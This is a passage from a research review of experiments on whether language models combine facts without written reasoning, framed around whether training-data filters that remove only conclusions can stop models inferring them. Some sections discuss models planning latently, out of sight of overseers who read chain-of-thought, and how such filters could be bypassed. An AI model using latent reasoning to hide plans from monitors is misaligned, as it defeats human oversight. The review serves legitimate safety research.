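That is much more than the small gains in SOCRATES, but the figures combine four tasks with 100 examples each, and only two are factual. One goes from a book through its author to the author's birth year, and the other goes from a park through its country to the capital. The remaining two tasks ask for the Spanish translation of an English word's antonym and for the result of adding 100 to a number and then doubling it. Khandelwal and Pavlick also did not check whether the head and answer appeared together in training text, and many documents mention both a well-known park and the capital of its country.

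The improvement also slowed as the models grew, with none between the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. But only the larger model had been fine-tuned to follow instructions, which may have affected how well it handled a bare list of examples.

Failure rates again varied widely between tasks. The 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 failed on 20% to 100% of the cases in which it could do the individual steps, depending on the task. How often it could do all the steps of a task separately did not predict how often it could do them together (r² = 0.00).

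### Models of 2025 and 2026

No available test repeats SOCRATES on current models with the same search of training documents. The closest is *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026). Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, asked models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. The bridge is 86 and the answer is radon. Other questions use an atomic number or a state's number of seats in Congress to pick out a year, then ask who won a Nobel Prize or an Oscar that year.

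Greenblatt tried to prevent shortcuts by joining facts that have little to do with each other. Few documents, for example, discuss both Tesla's death and radon. He also chose question types with many possible answers, so that always giving the most common one would be right less than 5% of the time.

GPT-4, from 2023, answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions correctly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answered 17% correctly and Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 46%. Placing filler tokens (the numbers from 1 to 300) after the question raised Opus 4's score to 31% and Gemini 3 Pro's to 60%.

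These scores are hard to reconcile with a fixed limit on latent composition. In SOCRATES, the best models reached only about 6% when the bridge was a year, and the bridge in most of Greenblatt's questions is also a number. The two tests use different questions, so their scores are not directly comparable. But GPT-4's 9.7% on Greenblatt's questions is close to GPT-4o's 7.6% on SOCRATES, which weakly suggests that his questions are not much easier overall.

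The measurement for Gemini 3 Pro is less certain than the others. Users can't switch off its reasoning, so Greenblatt started the answer for it and counted any response that included reasoning as wrong. The model might still have reasoned without the service reporting it. Greenblatt puts the chance that this greatly inflated the score at a bit under 10%. He notes that the output was limited to 20 tokens and that the model still failed at four-hop questions, which it should have solved easily with hidden reasoning.

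Part of the improvement since GPT-4 may also come from newer models knowing more of the facts. Greenblatt confirmed that Claude Opus 4.5 could answer 99.7% of the single-hop questions and, with written reasoning, 96.8% of the combined ones. For that model, accuracy without written reasoning is almost the same as latent composability. An older model may know fewer of the facts, in which case its accuracy would understate how well it combines the ones it knows.

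*ImplicitHop* (2026) tested versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, three recent open-weight models, with reasoning switched off. They correctly answered 37% to 64% of two-hop questions built from Wikidata, although they knew every fact involved, and at most 12% of questions with four or more hops. The researchers also put the facts into the prompt under invented names, mixed with 16 other chains of facts as decoys. With the facts in the prompt, all three models got at least 94% right for up to three hops. They could follow three steps without writing anything down, and had trouble mainly when they had to recall the facts from memory.

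In a different task from the same benchmark, models had to navigate an artificial network. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron almost always named a direct neighbour of the starting point, but named a point two steps away only 9% to 40% of the time. Another 12 models, with 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, showed the same drop from one step to two. This is weak evidence about remembered facts because the networks were supplied in the prompt, but it is evidence against the idea that the second step becomes easy once a model is big enough.

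On Greenblatt's questions, Opus 4 outperformed its successor, Opus 4.5. Anthropic does not disclose how many parameters either model has, so it is unclear whether Opus 4.5 did worse because it is smaller, because it was trained differently or for some other reason. The role of size is also uncertain for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (2026), Rohan Subramani found that it did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol in an informal test of 24 prompts, but he tentatively credits its looped design, not its size.

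### Does size barely help?

The evidence for this view consists mostly of averages, and an average over question types can hide a large improvement. For example, a test might have 1,000 two-hop questions for which the models know both facts, with a country as the bridge in 60 and a year in the other 940. A smaller model gets 40% of the country questions and 6% of the year questions right, scoring 8.0% overall. A larger model gets 80% of the country questions right but does no better on years. It is twice as good at one kind of composition, but its overall score is only 10.4%. If half the questions had a country as the bridge, the scores would be 23% and 43%.

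Something like this must affect GPT-4o's 7.6% average. If a model answers 80% of the country questions correctly and still averages 7.6%, those questions can make up at most about a tenth of the questions counted in the average. The low average then mainly reflects which questions the dataset contains. For a developer who filters out a conclusion that a model could infer by way of a country, the relevant figure would be much closer to 80%.

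Greenblatt's results show that a different mix of questions can remove almost all of one model's lead over another. On his full set of questions, Gemini 3 Pro scored 60% and Opus 4 scored 31%. When he restricted the test to facts he expected to be more familiar, about the chemical elements and the order in which US states joined the union, Opus 4 rose to 52% and Gemini 3 Pro fell to 53%. His best guess, in which he has low confidence, is that Gemini's lead came largely from knowing obscure award winners very well, which would mean that much of its apparent advantage in composition was better recall.

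Which facts a model knows also changes with its size, so the SOCRATES researchers compared models only on facts that all of them knew. The results for GPT-3 and Llama 3 were not limited in this way, so obscure facts that only the larger model knew could lower its average even if it did better on every question the smaller model could attempt.

A model may store a fact that it can't state directly. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) estimates that frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro have stored 95% to 98% of the facts in its test but fail to recall 26% to 34% of them when they must answer directly. With reasoning, they failed to recall only 11% to 12%, so many of the facts they couldn't state directly were still accessible. Two-hop tests therefore count fewer premises as known than a large model has stored. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, size improved storage more than recall,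 which fits the older finding that larger models gain facts faster than they learn to use them.

Comparisons between models are also hard to interpret because size rarely changes alone. GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from different companies and were built years apart, with different data, training methods and probably different architectures. The rise from 9.7% to 60% shows that something developers did over that time improved latent composition, but not how much of the improvement came from adding parameters. Comparisons within a model family isolate the effect of size better. Of these, the controlled test found small gains, and the less controlled one found larger gains that levelled off.

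Experiments on a single model confirm that composition can improve without a change in size. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* tests Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, on questions that go from a written work to its author and then to a fact about the author. When the prompt gave the title followed by "was written by", the correct author ranked among the model's ten most probable tokens for 78% of 1,302 works. When the prompt instead referred to "the person who wrote" the work, the author reached the top ten at that point in at most 0.1% of cases at any layer examined from 8 to 26. The model had stored the author's name as something to output, the same mismatch that appears in small models trained on symbols.

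The researchers then replaced the model's representation at the bridge with the one it forms when it reads the author's name. Accuracy on 758 two-hop questions rose from 27% to 39%. Only the model's representation of the intermediate answer changed, while its parameters and number of layers stayed the same. The model still got most of the questions wrong, so how it represents the intermediate answer can't be the whole explanation for its errors.

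The repair also did not carry over from one fact to others. A conversion rule fitted on half of the authors did not help with the other half. In another experiment, the researchers rewrote individual facts inside the model so that later steps could use them, which raised accuracy on questions involving those facts from 75% to 89%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same text lowered it to 57%. Rewriting 120 facts about one relation barely changed accuracy on the model's other facts about that relation, which went from 54% to 56%. At least in this model, whether two facts combine depends heavily on how the model learned each of them.

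## Facts learned in separate documents

Even the SOCRATES researchers could only approximate what a commercial model had read, so they could not fully rule out shortcuts. Invented facts avoid this problem, because no earlier text can have connected a couple and a city that a researcher made up. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) used invented facts in *The Two-Hop Curse* to test whether a model can combine two facts it learned from different documents. Their answer in November 2024 was an unqualified no. They later revised the paper into *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, which gives a more qualified answer, mainly because of one added experiment.

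A developer who uses a conclusion-only filter faces nearly the same question. The premises left in the training data will usually be in different documents, because the filter removes documents that state the conclusion, and a document that contains both premises will often state it too.

### Two invented facts

The researchers made up 693 triplets of a person, that person's spouse and the city where the spouse was born. In one, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in Showing. The names are odd because the researchers chose words that Llama 3 treats as single tokens, so that a direct answer takes only one token.

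For 450 of the triplets, the training data included the two single facts and the two-hop question (such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?"), answered once with written steps and once directly. These examples were meant to teach the model to combine facts. For the other 243 triplets, the training data included only the two single facts, each in its own short question and answer, and the researchers kept the two-hop questions for the test. With 30 paraphrases of every item, there were 68,580 training examples.

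After fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o had all learned the single facts. All four did well on the unseen two-hop questions when they could write out their reasoning, but stayed at chance when they couldn't.

Accuracy can miss partial progress, such as a model ranking the right city second. The researchers therefore also measured the loss on the correct answer, −log p(answer | question), which falls whenever the model gives the right city even slightly more probability. They compared this with the loss on answers shuffled among the questions. For Llama and Qwen, the two models whose loss they could measure, these losses were almost identical throughout training. This comparison gave no evidence that the models had learned anything about which city went with which question.

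The format of the test can't explain the failure, because each prompt contained 20 worked examples, and for the two open models the researchers allowed only valid answers as output. The models had also done more than memorize the training questions, since they used the single facts in written reasoning on questions they had never seen. A perfect score on the single facts would not show this by itself, because the researchers checked those facts with the same questions they had used in training.

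GPT-4o is the only large model in the experiment, and its failure is weaker evidence than it seems because it did worse than GPT-4o-mini even with CoT. Balesni and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's fine-tuning service is worse at teaching new facts to the larger model.

The result also fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that small models trained from scratch failed when both facts had appeared only as single statements, as the facts in the 243 test triplets had. Each of the other 450 bridge entities appeared in only one two-hop question, and Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made memorising the answers easier for the models than learning the general skill.

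### Two attempts at a repair

The second experiment was an attempt to make Llama 3 8B succeed by intervening in its layers. The first intervention addressed the possibility that the model finds the bridge entity, Hay, too late, which would happen if "Russ is married to Hay" sits in a later layer than "Hay was born in Showing". But if order were the only obstacle and facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of all pairs would be in the right order by chance, and accuracy should have been around 50% rather than zero.

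To force the right order, the researchers trained only layers 0 to 12 on the first facts and only layers 12 to 24 on the second facts. They then trained all the layers on two-hop questions and went through the whole sequence twice. The loss on unseen questions fell slightly but stayed close to chance.

This may have failed because the model represents an entity differently as an output than as an input, a mismatch that Lin and colleagues studied. When layers 12 to 24 learned where Hay was born, the name "Hay" was in the prompt, so they learned to respond to Hay as a name the model had read. In the two-hop question, they would instead receive whatever the lower layers produce when the model recalls that Russ's spouse is Hay. Balesni and colleagues speculate that this mismatch is the general cause of the failure.

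The second attempt trained the model to represent the bridge entity partway through the forward pass. The researchers took the model's representation at layer 10, at the last token of the phrase that describes the bridge entity, and added a second term to the loss:

L = L_LM + c · L_aux

L_LM is the ordinary prediction loss, c is a small weight, and L_aux is low when the representation points to the bridge entity. One version of L_aux rewarded a representation that the logit lens would decode as "Hay". The other rewarded a representation similar to the model's input vector for the name "Hay", which addresses the mismatch almost directly.

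Neither version helped. L_aux fell to zero on the training questions but stayed high on new ones, so the model had learned the right bridge entity for each of those questions but not how to find one for a new question. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a correct bridge representation would have been enough, since the model never reliably produced one for the test questions. The experiment also gave the model no incentive to use the bridge entity for a second lookup, as Balesni and colleagues point out.

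### Facts that share a document

In the third experiment, the researchers put both facts about each triplet into one training example and kept the rest of the first set-up the same. For example, the reply to a request to hear about Russ named his wife and then her birthplace. Llama 3 8B now answered some of the unseen two-hop questions correctly without CoT. It also did so without fine-tuning when the prompt contained both facts in random order, mixed with the facts of ten other triplets.

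The success with facts in the prompt is easier to explain. Attention can reach both statements directly, so the model doesn't have to recall anything from its parameters.

When two facts share a training document, the model may not need two steps to combine them. If "Showing" follows "Russ" in the same text, the model learns to predict Showing directly from Russ and can skip Hay. The order matters because of the reversal curse, Lukas Berglund and colleagues' finding that a model trained on "A is B" often can't go from B to A. For example, a model trained on "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space" may be unable to say who the first woman in space was. The researchers who built the shared documents therefore always put the fact about Russ first.

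They also tested what happens when other text separates the two facts. A sentence about the couple's heights and their love of climbing made little difference. Facts about three other triplets lowered accuracy, but it stayed above chance. With ten other triplets, accuracy fell to chance, although the loss was still lower than for shuffled answers.

A commenter discussing the paper on an online forum argued that even the result with three other triplets might be mere association, because the model could have linked Russ to every city in the document and picked one. Balesni and colleagues were sympathetic to the view that success in the same-document setting "probably doesn't count as true reasoning", and wished they had compared the model's performance with guessing among the document's cities.

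The commenter repeated the experiment with a different random seed and got about 25% correct, compared with about 5% in the paper. This made the commenter more confident that the model was reasoning. But a document with three extra triplets contains four cities, so a model that remembered the document and guessed among them would also score 25%. The difference between the two runs mainly shows how much chance affects these results, and Balesni and colleagues agreed that the variance is high.

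For a filter, a direct association from Russ to Showing is as bad as reasoning through Hay, as it was with identity bridges.

### One invented fact and one real fact

The experiment that changed the paper's message appears only in the revision. It builds on *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024), which found that a model fine-tuned on "John Doe lives in Tokyo" could answer "Japanese" when asked what language people in John Doe's city speak. The fact about John Doe was new, but the model had learned during pretraining that people in Tokyo speak Japanese.

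Feng and colleagues had linked people only to cities, so Balesni and colleagues tried a wider range of entities. They made 17 sets of about 20 invented facts, each set linking fictional people to a different kind of real entity. In one set, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on these facts alone, with no two-hop examples, and then asked questions such as who created Nadia's favourite language. The link from Scala to its creator, Martin Odersky, could come only from pretraining.

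The model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. Without CoT, it correctly answered an average of roughly 20% of the two-hop questions across 63 question types. Its loss on the correct answers was also well below its loss on shuffled answers. A model could get some questions right by giving a common answer, such as a popular year, but that would lower both losses equally.

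The 20% understates how well the model combined facts, because it knew only about 65% of the second facts. If all its correct answers came from questions where it knew both facts, its latent composability was about 20/65, or 31%. This is a rough estimate from two averages, but it is far above the chance-level result with two invented facts.

Balesni and colleagues say that no shortcut could produce this result, which seems right for most of the questions. In a few cases, a name might hint at the answer. For example, they mention Finland as a possible country of birth for Nadia, and Virtanen is a Finnish surname. But nothing in her name suggests Scala, and no text written before the experiment could connect her with Odersky.

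The two experiments also differed in their training. The half-invented facts had no paraphrases, and the model saw each of them 20 times, at a lower learning rate. In preliminary tests, Balesni and colleagues found that these differences did not explain the gap. The remaining difference is that the second fact and the bridge entity were real in one experiment and invented in the other.

### From a "curse" to a warning about method

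The first version conjectured that language models cannot combine separately learned facts at all without chain of thought, and called this the "two-hop curse". It compared this to the reversal curse and suggested that latent reasoning might be fundamentally limited. It also suggested that this could be good for safety, because AI agents might be able to plan only in writing, where overseers could read the plans.

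The revision drops the word "curse" and states that models are "undeniably capable of latent two-hop reasoning". Balesni and colleagues later wrote that they had expected something like the reversal curse and might have over-updated when they didn't find it. But they still called latent two-hop reasoning unreliable, pointing to the 20% average. To judge whether overseers can rely on written reasoning, they now recommend testing agents on harmful tasks while another model monitors the agents' chain of thought.

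Balesni and colleagues' treatment of real-world facts changed in the same direction. In the first version, they tested nine leading models on questions from Biran and colleagues' dataset, counting only questions where the model knew both facts. All nine did much worse without CoT. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open model tested, scored 0% on around half of the question categories. A category with few questions can score 0% by chance, but with CoT the model got some answers right in most categories. Balesni and colleagues took these results as support for the curse, and guessed that the successes without CoT came from facts that had appeared together in pretraining.

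The revised chart covers about twice as many models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5. The gap between answers with and without CoT remains, but Balesni and colleagues now note in the caption that it may be shrinking as models get larger. They warn that memorisation could explain this. They used the same shortcut check as Biran and colleagues but, unlike the SOCRATES researchers, did not search training data for the answers. The chart also leaves out reasoning models, because users can't always switch off their CoT, and it predates much stronger models.

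Balesni and colleagues call a right answer that comes from memory or a shortcut a spurious success. The same model can both combine facts and use shortcuts. They cite an analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which found some circuits that go through the bridge entity and others that skip it. In a spurious failure, a model that could combine facts learned in the normal way fails because the experiment is artificial.

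### Was the failure with invented facts spurious?

Some evidence suggests that fine-tuned facts behave like pretrained ones. The 30 paraphrases imitate the varied wording of ordinary text, and the models could reason with the facts in writing. Balesni and colleagues also note that the reversal curse affects facts from both pretraining and fine-tuning, so the two kinds of facts share at least one failure of this kind.

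A model that recalls single facts perfectly may still be unable to build on them. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, distinguish active facts, which support further learning, from inert ones, which a model can only recall. They assigned each continent an arbitrary animal and fine-tuned models to match places with their continent's animal, such as Paris with "crab", without mentioning continents. They then tested whether the models would also match "crab" with Munich, which is also in Europe but was not in the fine-tuning data.

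They ran this test on 70 relations and 11 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. The best predictor of success was how easily a simple linear classifier could read the original answer (here, the continent) from the model's representation of the city before fine-tuning. Within each model, the correlation across relations was between 0.87 and 0.92. It was still at least 0.70 after they controlled for how well the model recalled the facts, how often the cities or other subjects appeared in pretraining text, and the size of the relation. The test measures learning from new examples rather than answering two-hop questions, and all the facts tested came from pretraining. Still, it shows that a model can recall two facts equally well and yet be able to do much more with one than with the other.

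How a model retrieves a fine-tuned fact may matter too. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* copies selected parameters from a fine-tuned model into the original one to see which ones a new fact depends on. It finds that the model can add the information while reading the entity's name or recall it at the last token, just before answering, and that some facts need both pathways. A two-hop question never includes the bridge entity's name, so a model that retrieves the second fact only while reading that name could not retrieve it. This could explain the failure with Russ and Hay, although nobody has tested it on them.

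Hay is also an unusual bridge entity. She appears in only two of the facts the model was trained on, while Scala appears in many documents, sometimes as the language someone uses and sometimes as the subject of further facts. A forum commenter suggested that a model with so little information about Hay may not have formed a concept of her at all, which Balesni and colleagues found plausible. They said they had no good explanation for the difference between real and invented facts, but guessed that a bridge entity may need to appear in many facts, in both roles, or in other two-hop questions.

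A related explanation is that pretraining had already given the model practice in using facts about Scala as a second step. Feng and colleagues hypothesise that models learn to draw implications during pretraining, when they come across implications of facts they already know. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* finds evidence that a model has to learn each fact twice to combine it with another without writing out its reasoning, but only once to do so with chain of thought (CoT). The half-invented experiment can't separate the effect of practice from that of familiarity, because pretraining gave the model both for Scala.

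### What a filter would face

A real conclusion-only filter will miss some documents that state the conclusion, but in the half-invented experiment, no training document could have stated who created Nadia's favourite language. Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, still gave the right answer about a fifth of the time.

The experiment with two invented facts looks much better for filtering, but it is less like real filtering. A model would learn the facts a developer leaves in the data during pretraining, not in a short round of fine-tuning, and the bridge entity would usually be familiar, such as a well-known chemical or technique, rather than a person mentioned in only two sentences. If the model fails to combine the facts because the bridge entity is obscure or because it hasn't practised using the second fact, that failure would protect only conclusions reached through obscure material.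 None of the four experiments tests two pretrained facts that the researchers knew came from separate documents, which would require control over the pretraining data.

The same-document result also affects how a developer should build the filter. Oji and colleagues deleted sentences that mention both ends of an unwanted fact. If a developer used that rule to hide where Russ's spouse was born, the filter would keep the text "Russ is married to Hay. Hay was born in Showing", because neither sentence mentions both Russ and Showing. Llama 3 8B learned to answer the two-hop question from text like this. Removing every document or paragraph that mentions both would catch it, but would also delete more harmless text. The tests with inserted triplets suggest that the danger is smaller when many unrelated facts separate the two premises, but even with ten triplets in between, the loss showed that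 the model had learned something about the answer.

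## What pretraining must supply: exposure, data and capacity

Llama 3 8B may have been able to use real facts about Scala because Scala was familiar, or because pretraining had given it practice in using those facts as a second step. Researchers can't separate these effects in a finished model, but they can in small models trained from scratch on text they control.

### Facts that a model has only seen on their own

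Karmim and colleagues invented 100,000 people and gave each six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer, plus one friend and one enemy. They split them into two groups of 50,000, keeping each person in the same group as their friend and enemy. The pretraining text contained biographies of all 100,000 people. It also contained sentences that combined two facts, but only for one group, called the exposed group.

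They trained GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model with 124 million parameters, on this text. They then fine-tuned it on questions about three quarters of the exposed group and tested it on the remaining quarter and on the unexposed group. When the pretraining text contained only biographies, the model answered 97% of the single-hop questions and 1% of the two-hop questions correctly.

The researchers tried nine additions to the biographies, in ordinary English or as structured records. Some left out the bridge entity ("Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford") and others named it ("Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford"). The table shows two-hop accuracy for five of the nine.

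| Text added for the exposed group | Exposed people | Unexposed people |
|---|---|---|
| Single facts as records | 1% | 1% |
| Combined facts in English, bridge named | 2% | 2% |
| Combined facts in English, bridge left out | 54% | 1% |
| Combined facts as records, bridge left out | 71% | 1% |
| Combined facts in both styles, with and without the bridge | 76% | 1% |

None of the nine raised accuracy above 2% for unexposed people, and the same was true in a model built like Llama. Sentences that named the bridge did not help on their own, probably because once "Delia Crane" is in the text, a model needs only her birthplace to predict "Ashford". Practice with two hops also did not improve accuracy on three-hop questions, which stayed at 1% to 2% even for exposed people.

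The 76% probably overstates how well the model combined facts, because the pretraining text may have included the answers. A sentence without a bridge, such as "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford", states the combined fact directly. Karmim and colleagues kept the test questions out of fine-tuning, but they do not describe keeping the same combined facts out of pretraining. The English sentences without a bridge added about 70 million tokens for 800,000 possible two-hop facts, or about 87 tokens per fact, which is enough to state each one several times.

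Two other figures also suggest that the model wasn't working through the bridge entity. The version that scored 76% on two-hop questions could name the bridge entity, a person's friend or enemy, only 60% of the time. It also scored only 60% on the questions where it knew both facts, and it should have done better on those if it had worked through the bridge entity. This evidence is tentative, because the paper's single-hop figures don't fully agree with one another. But Karmim and colleagues also think that the added text taught associations about particular people rather than a reusable way of combining facts.

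A conclusion-only filter would delete sentences like these, so the unexposed group is closer to what the filter would leave. The model failed completely on that group. Increasing the model's size did not help, as models with 124, 354 and 774 million parameters all scored 1%. The pretraining text in that comparison contained no combined facts, so the result shows that size can't replace exposure, but not how much a larger model gains from exposure.

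### Which of the two facts needs practice

The model had no practice using the unexposed people in either the first or the second hop, so this experiment can't show which one matters. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, had already separated the two, using the same kind of invented symbols as Zhang and colleagues. They removed every training question that used certain facts as the second hop. The model still saw these facts as single statements and as first hops.

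The model then failed on new questions that needed those facts as the second hop, but did as well as before on all other questions. Partway through training, it was also more accurate on questions whose second fact had appeared more often as a second hop. General practice at combining facts is not enough, because the model has to practise with the particular fact. Ye and colleagues call this requirement query-level exposure.

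Even when trained only on two-hop questions and answers, without the single facts stated separately, the model learned to answer new two-hop questions, though it took longer. In another test, the training data left out some single facts but kept the two-hop questions that depended on them, and the model could still state the missing facts. So if developers filter a premise out of training data, a model may still recover it from text that uses the premise without stating it.

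As Zhang and colleagues also found, the model could use a fact it had not practised combining with others as the first hop. This worked when the model had practised combining 80% of the facts, but failed at 50% and 30%. In three-hop questions, only the first fact could be unpractised.

Ye and colleagues give the same explanation as Zhang and colleagues, which is that the model comes to represent the bridge entity in much the same way regardless of which fact led to it. Ye and colleagues add that this extends to unpractised facts only when practised ones are common enough.

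### The late switch from memorising to combining

In *Grokking of Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2024), Boshi Wang and colleagues found that transformers given this practice learned to combine facts only through grokking. The models first memorised their training examples and did badly on new ones, then started to get the new ones right after much more training on the same data.

In experiments by Ye and colleagues, the model first memorised the single facts and the training questions. Much later it began to answer new questions that combined practised facts, and later still it could answer questions whose first fact was unpractised. The researchers trained the model for up to three weeks to see this last stage.

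A model can fit its training questions either by memorising each answer separately or by storing the facts and combining them. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier research which found that both solutions develop during training. Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, which favours the solution that can fit the questions with smaller parameters. Each additional question gives the model another answer to memorise but adds little to what it needs for combining facts, so more training questions encourage a switch from memorising to combining.

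Boshi Wang and colleagues also tested comparisons, such as which of two people is older. The models succeeded at these even with facts they had never practised combining. This fits the diagnosis that the upper layers can't look up unpractised facts, because the two lookups in a comparison don't depend on each other and can both happen in the lower layers. A filter that relies on models failing to chain facts may therefore do little to prevent conclusions that come from comparing two facts.

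It is unclear how grokking carries over to ordinary pretraining. Karmim and colleagues trained their models on 39.3 billion tokens, which is about 650 passes through their 60 million tokens of biographies. Developers don't usually repeat web text that often. But well-known facts appear in many web documents, so a model might see them often enough to learn to combine them, while only memorising obscure ones.

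### Storing a fact twice

If the upper layers can't use a fact stored lower down, the model needs a second copy. David Johnston and colleagues tested this in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* by measuring how much information models of different sizes could store.

Suppose there are 1,024 people, each with 16 relations, such as a boss and a best friend, and that each relation points to one of the 1,024 people at random. Storing one such fact takes 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. For N people with R relations each, the model could store the answers to all two-hop questions in three ways:

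| What the model stores | Formula | Bits | Parameters at 2 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every fact once, used for both hops | N × R × log₂N | 163,840 | 81,920 |
| Every fact twice, once for each hop | 2 × N × R × log₂N | 327,680 | 163,840 |
| Every two-hop answer separately | N × R² × log₂N | 2,621,440 | 1,310,720 |

The last column uses an estimate by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li that a well-trained transformer can memorise about 2 bits per parameter. The example leaves out people's names and the parameters needed to read the question. By this estimate, a model with 120,000 parameters could store every fact once but not twice, so it could answer all the two-hop questions only if it could use the same copy for both hops.

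Johnston and colleagues trained models with 250,000 to 15 million parameters on sets of 1,000 to 250,000 invented people. They used each model's loss to estimate how much information it had stored. When the models answered directly, the results fitted storing two copies of the facts better than either alternative. With chain of thought, the models did better than they could have if they had needed two copies, and came close to the limit for one copy. This makes sense because a model that writes down the bridge entity can use the same stored facts again in a new forward pass.

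The evidence is indirect, and Johnston and colleagues say it isn't conclusive. Their models stored only about 1.6 bits per parameter on single facts, and the 12-layer models gave less consistent results than the 4-layer ones. They also trained simple classifiers to identify the bridge entity from the models' internal representations, but the classifiers did no better on models that seemed to combine facts than on models that seemed to memorise.

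Tests on new questions support the idea of two copies, though. The models answered new two-hop questions correctly if they had practised each fact in the position where the question used it, and failed if either fact lacked that practice. This conflicts with the finding by Ye and colleagues that models can succeed without such practice on the first fact. Johnston and colleagues used smaller models and English-like questions, but no experiment shows whether this explains the conflicting results.

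Lack of capacity can also stop a model from learning to combine facts. In one experiment, Johnston and colleagues gave each person 4 relations instead of 17 and kept ten two-hop questions for every single-hop one. Small models then memorised individual two-hop answers until they had no room left. They could have scored much better by learning the single facts and combining them, but they would first have had to get worse at those answers to make room.

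Larger models are unlikely to run out of room in this way. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters could hold 200 billion bits. Picking one entity out of a million takes about 20 bits, so the model could store 10 billion such facts once, or 5 billion twice. It needs much of that capacity for other things, but it should still have room for second copies of a great many facts.

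But spare capacity alone doesn't make a model store a second copy of a fact. The facts about the 100,000 people in Karmim and colleagues' study take up at most about 14 million bits, not counting names. Their smallest model could hold about 248 million bits, yet it still failed on the unexposed group. Storing those facts a second time would not have helped it predict the training text.

### When a larger model does worse

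More capacity could even be harmful if a model uses it to memorise. Karmim and colleagues cite a paper for the claim that scaling can worsen models' failure to combine facts. The current version of that paper, *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025), supports a weaker conclusion.

Xinyi Wang and colleagues trained models from scratch on collections of facts with some of the implied facts missing. For example, the data might say that A is B's father and B is C's father, but leave out that A is C's grandfather. The model then had to pick the missing person from ten options. One collection held 310,116 real facts about 14,505 entities, and the researchers also generated artificial collections.

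When Xinyi Wang and colleagues trained models for a long time, the loss on missing facts first fell as models got larger and then rose again, while the loss on the training data kept falling. The larger models had overfitted, fitting the training data more closely at the expense of new cases. But at their best point in training, larger models could match the best smaller one. They did worse only if training went on too long.

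The optimal model size also grew with the number of facts, and performance improved. The researchers estimate that a model of the optimal size can reason over at most about 0.008 bits per parameter. That is 250 times less than the 2 bits per parameter it can memorise, although the two figures measure different things, since the 0.008 bits refer to how hard it is to search the network of facts. If the estimate held for web text, combining facts would need far more parameters than storing them, which would favour large models.

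This experiment is close to a small-scale conclusion-only filter, because the training data contains the premises and other conclusions of the same kind but not the conclusion being tested. Its questions differ from two-hop questions because the model sees a single relation, "grandfather", and has to learn from other families what it implies. The test may be too easy. The researchers chose the nine wrong options at random, so a model that knows only whether the answer should be a person or a place can often rule out several of them.

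### Longer chains need more examples and more layers

Yao and colleagues measured how much training a model needs as the number of hops grows. Their larger dataset has 500 invented people in five tiers of 100. Each person has 20 relations, such as teacher or instructor, to people in the next tier. They trained GPT-2 Small from scratch on everyone's profile and a random sample of questions, such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", then tested it on the remaining questions.

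| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Share of possible questions | Average uses of each final fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% | 10 |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% | 100 |
| 4 | 16 million | 2 million | 12.5% | 1,000 |

"Needed" here means the smallest amount tested that gave more than 80% accuracy. For two hops, 20,000 was the smallest amount tested, so fewer might have been enough. With 1 million four-hop questions, the model scored only 6.3%.

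The number of training examples required grows about tenfold with each hop, mainly because there are more combinations of relations. With 20 relations, there are 400 possible two-hop combinations and 160,000 four-hop ones. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation for each of the first two hops, the model learned four-hop questions from just 20,000 examples. Real text may be easier to learn from because some combinations, such as a singer's mother, come up much more often than others, such as the employer of a sponsor's tutor.

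In tests on the smaller dataset, GPT-2 Medium and Large, with up to about 770 million parameters, needed the same number of training questions as GPT-2 Small. Starting from a pretrained GPT-2 did not help either.

The order of training made a bigger difference. After training on 32,000 two-hop questions and then 100,000 three-hop questions, the model needed only 100,000 four-hop questions instead of 2 million. Mixing all three kinds from the start gave only modest gains. Yao and colleagues think that each stage builds on lookups the model has already learned.

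They also tested models with different numbers of layers on the smaller dataset, using enough training questions for a 12-layer model to succeed. With two layers, the model got 31% of two-hop questions right, and with three it got 96%. Three-hop questions took four layers to reach 100%, and four-hop questions took five layers to reach 95%. In this setting, a model needed roughly one layer more than the number of hops. Pretrained models have many more layers than that, so a lack of layers can't fully explain their failures.

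Yao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of layers L for k hops:

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

Here p is the number of bits per stored value, d is the width of the representations and H is the number of attention heads. The proof relies on the relations coming before the person's name in the question. A model can't look ahead, so it has to process the relations without knowing whom they apply to. Attention then has to carry enough information about the whole chain to the tokens that follow. The number of possible chains grows exponentially with k, so the information needed to tell them apart grows in proportion to k. The proof also assumes that the person named doesn't affect where the model directs its attention.

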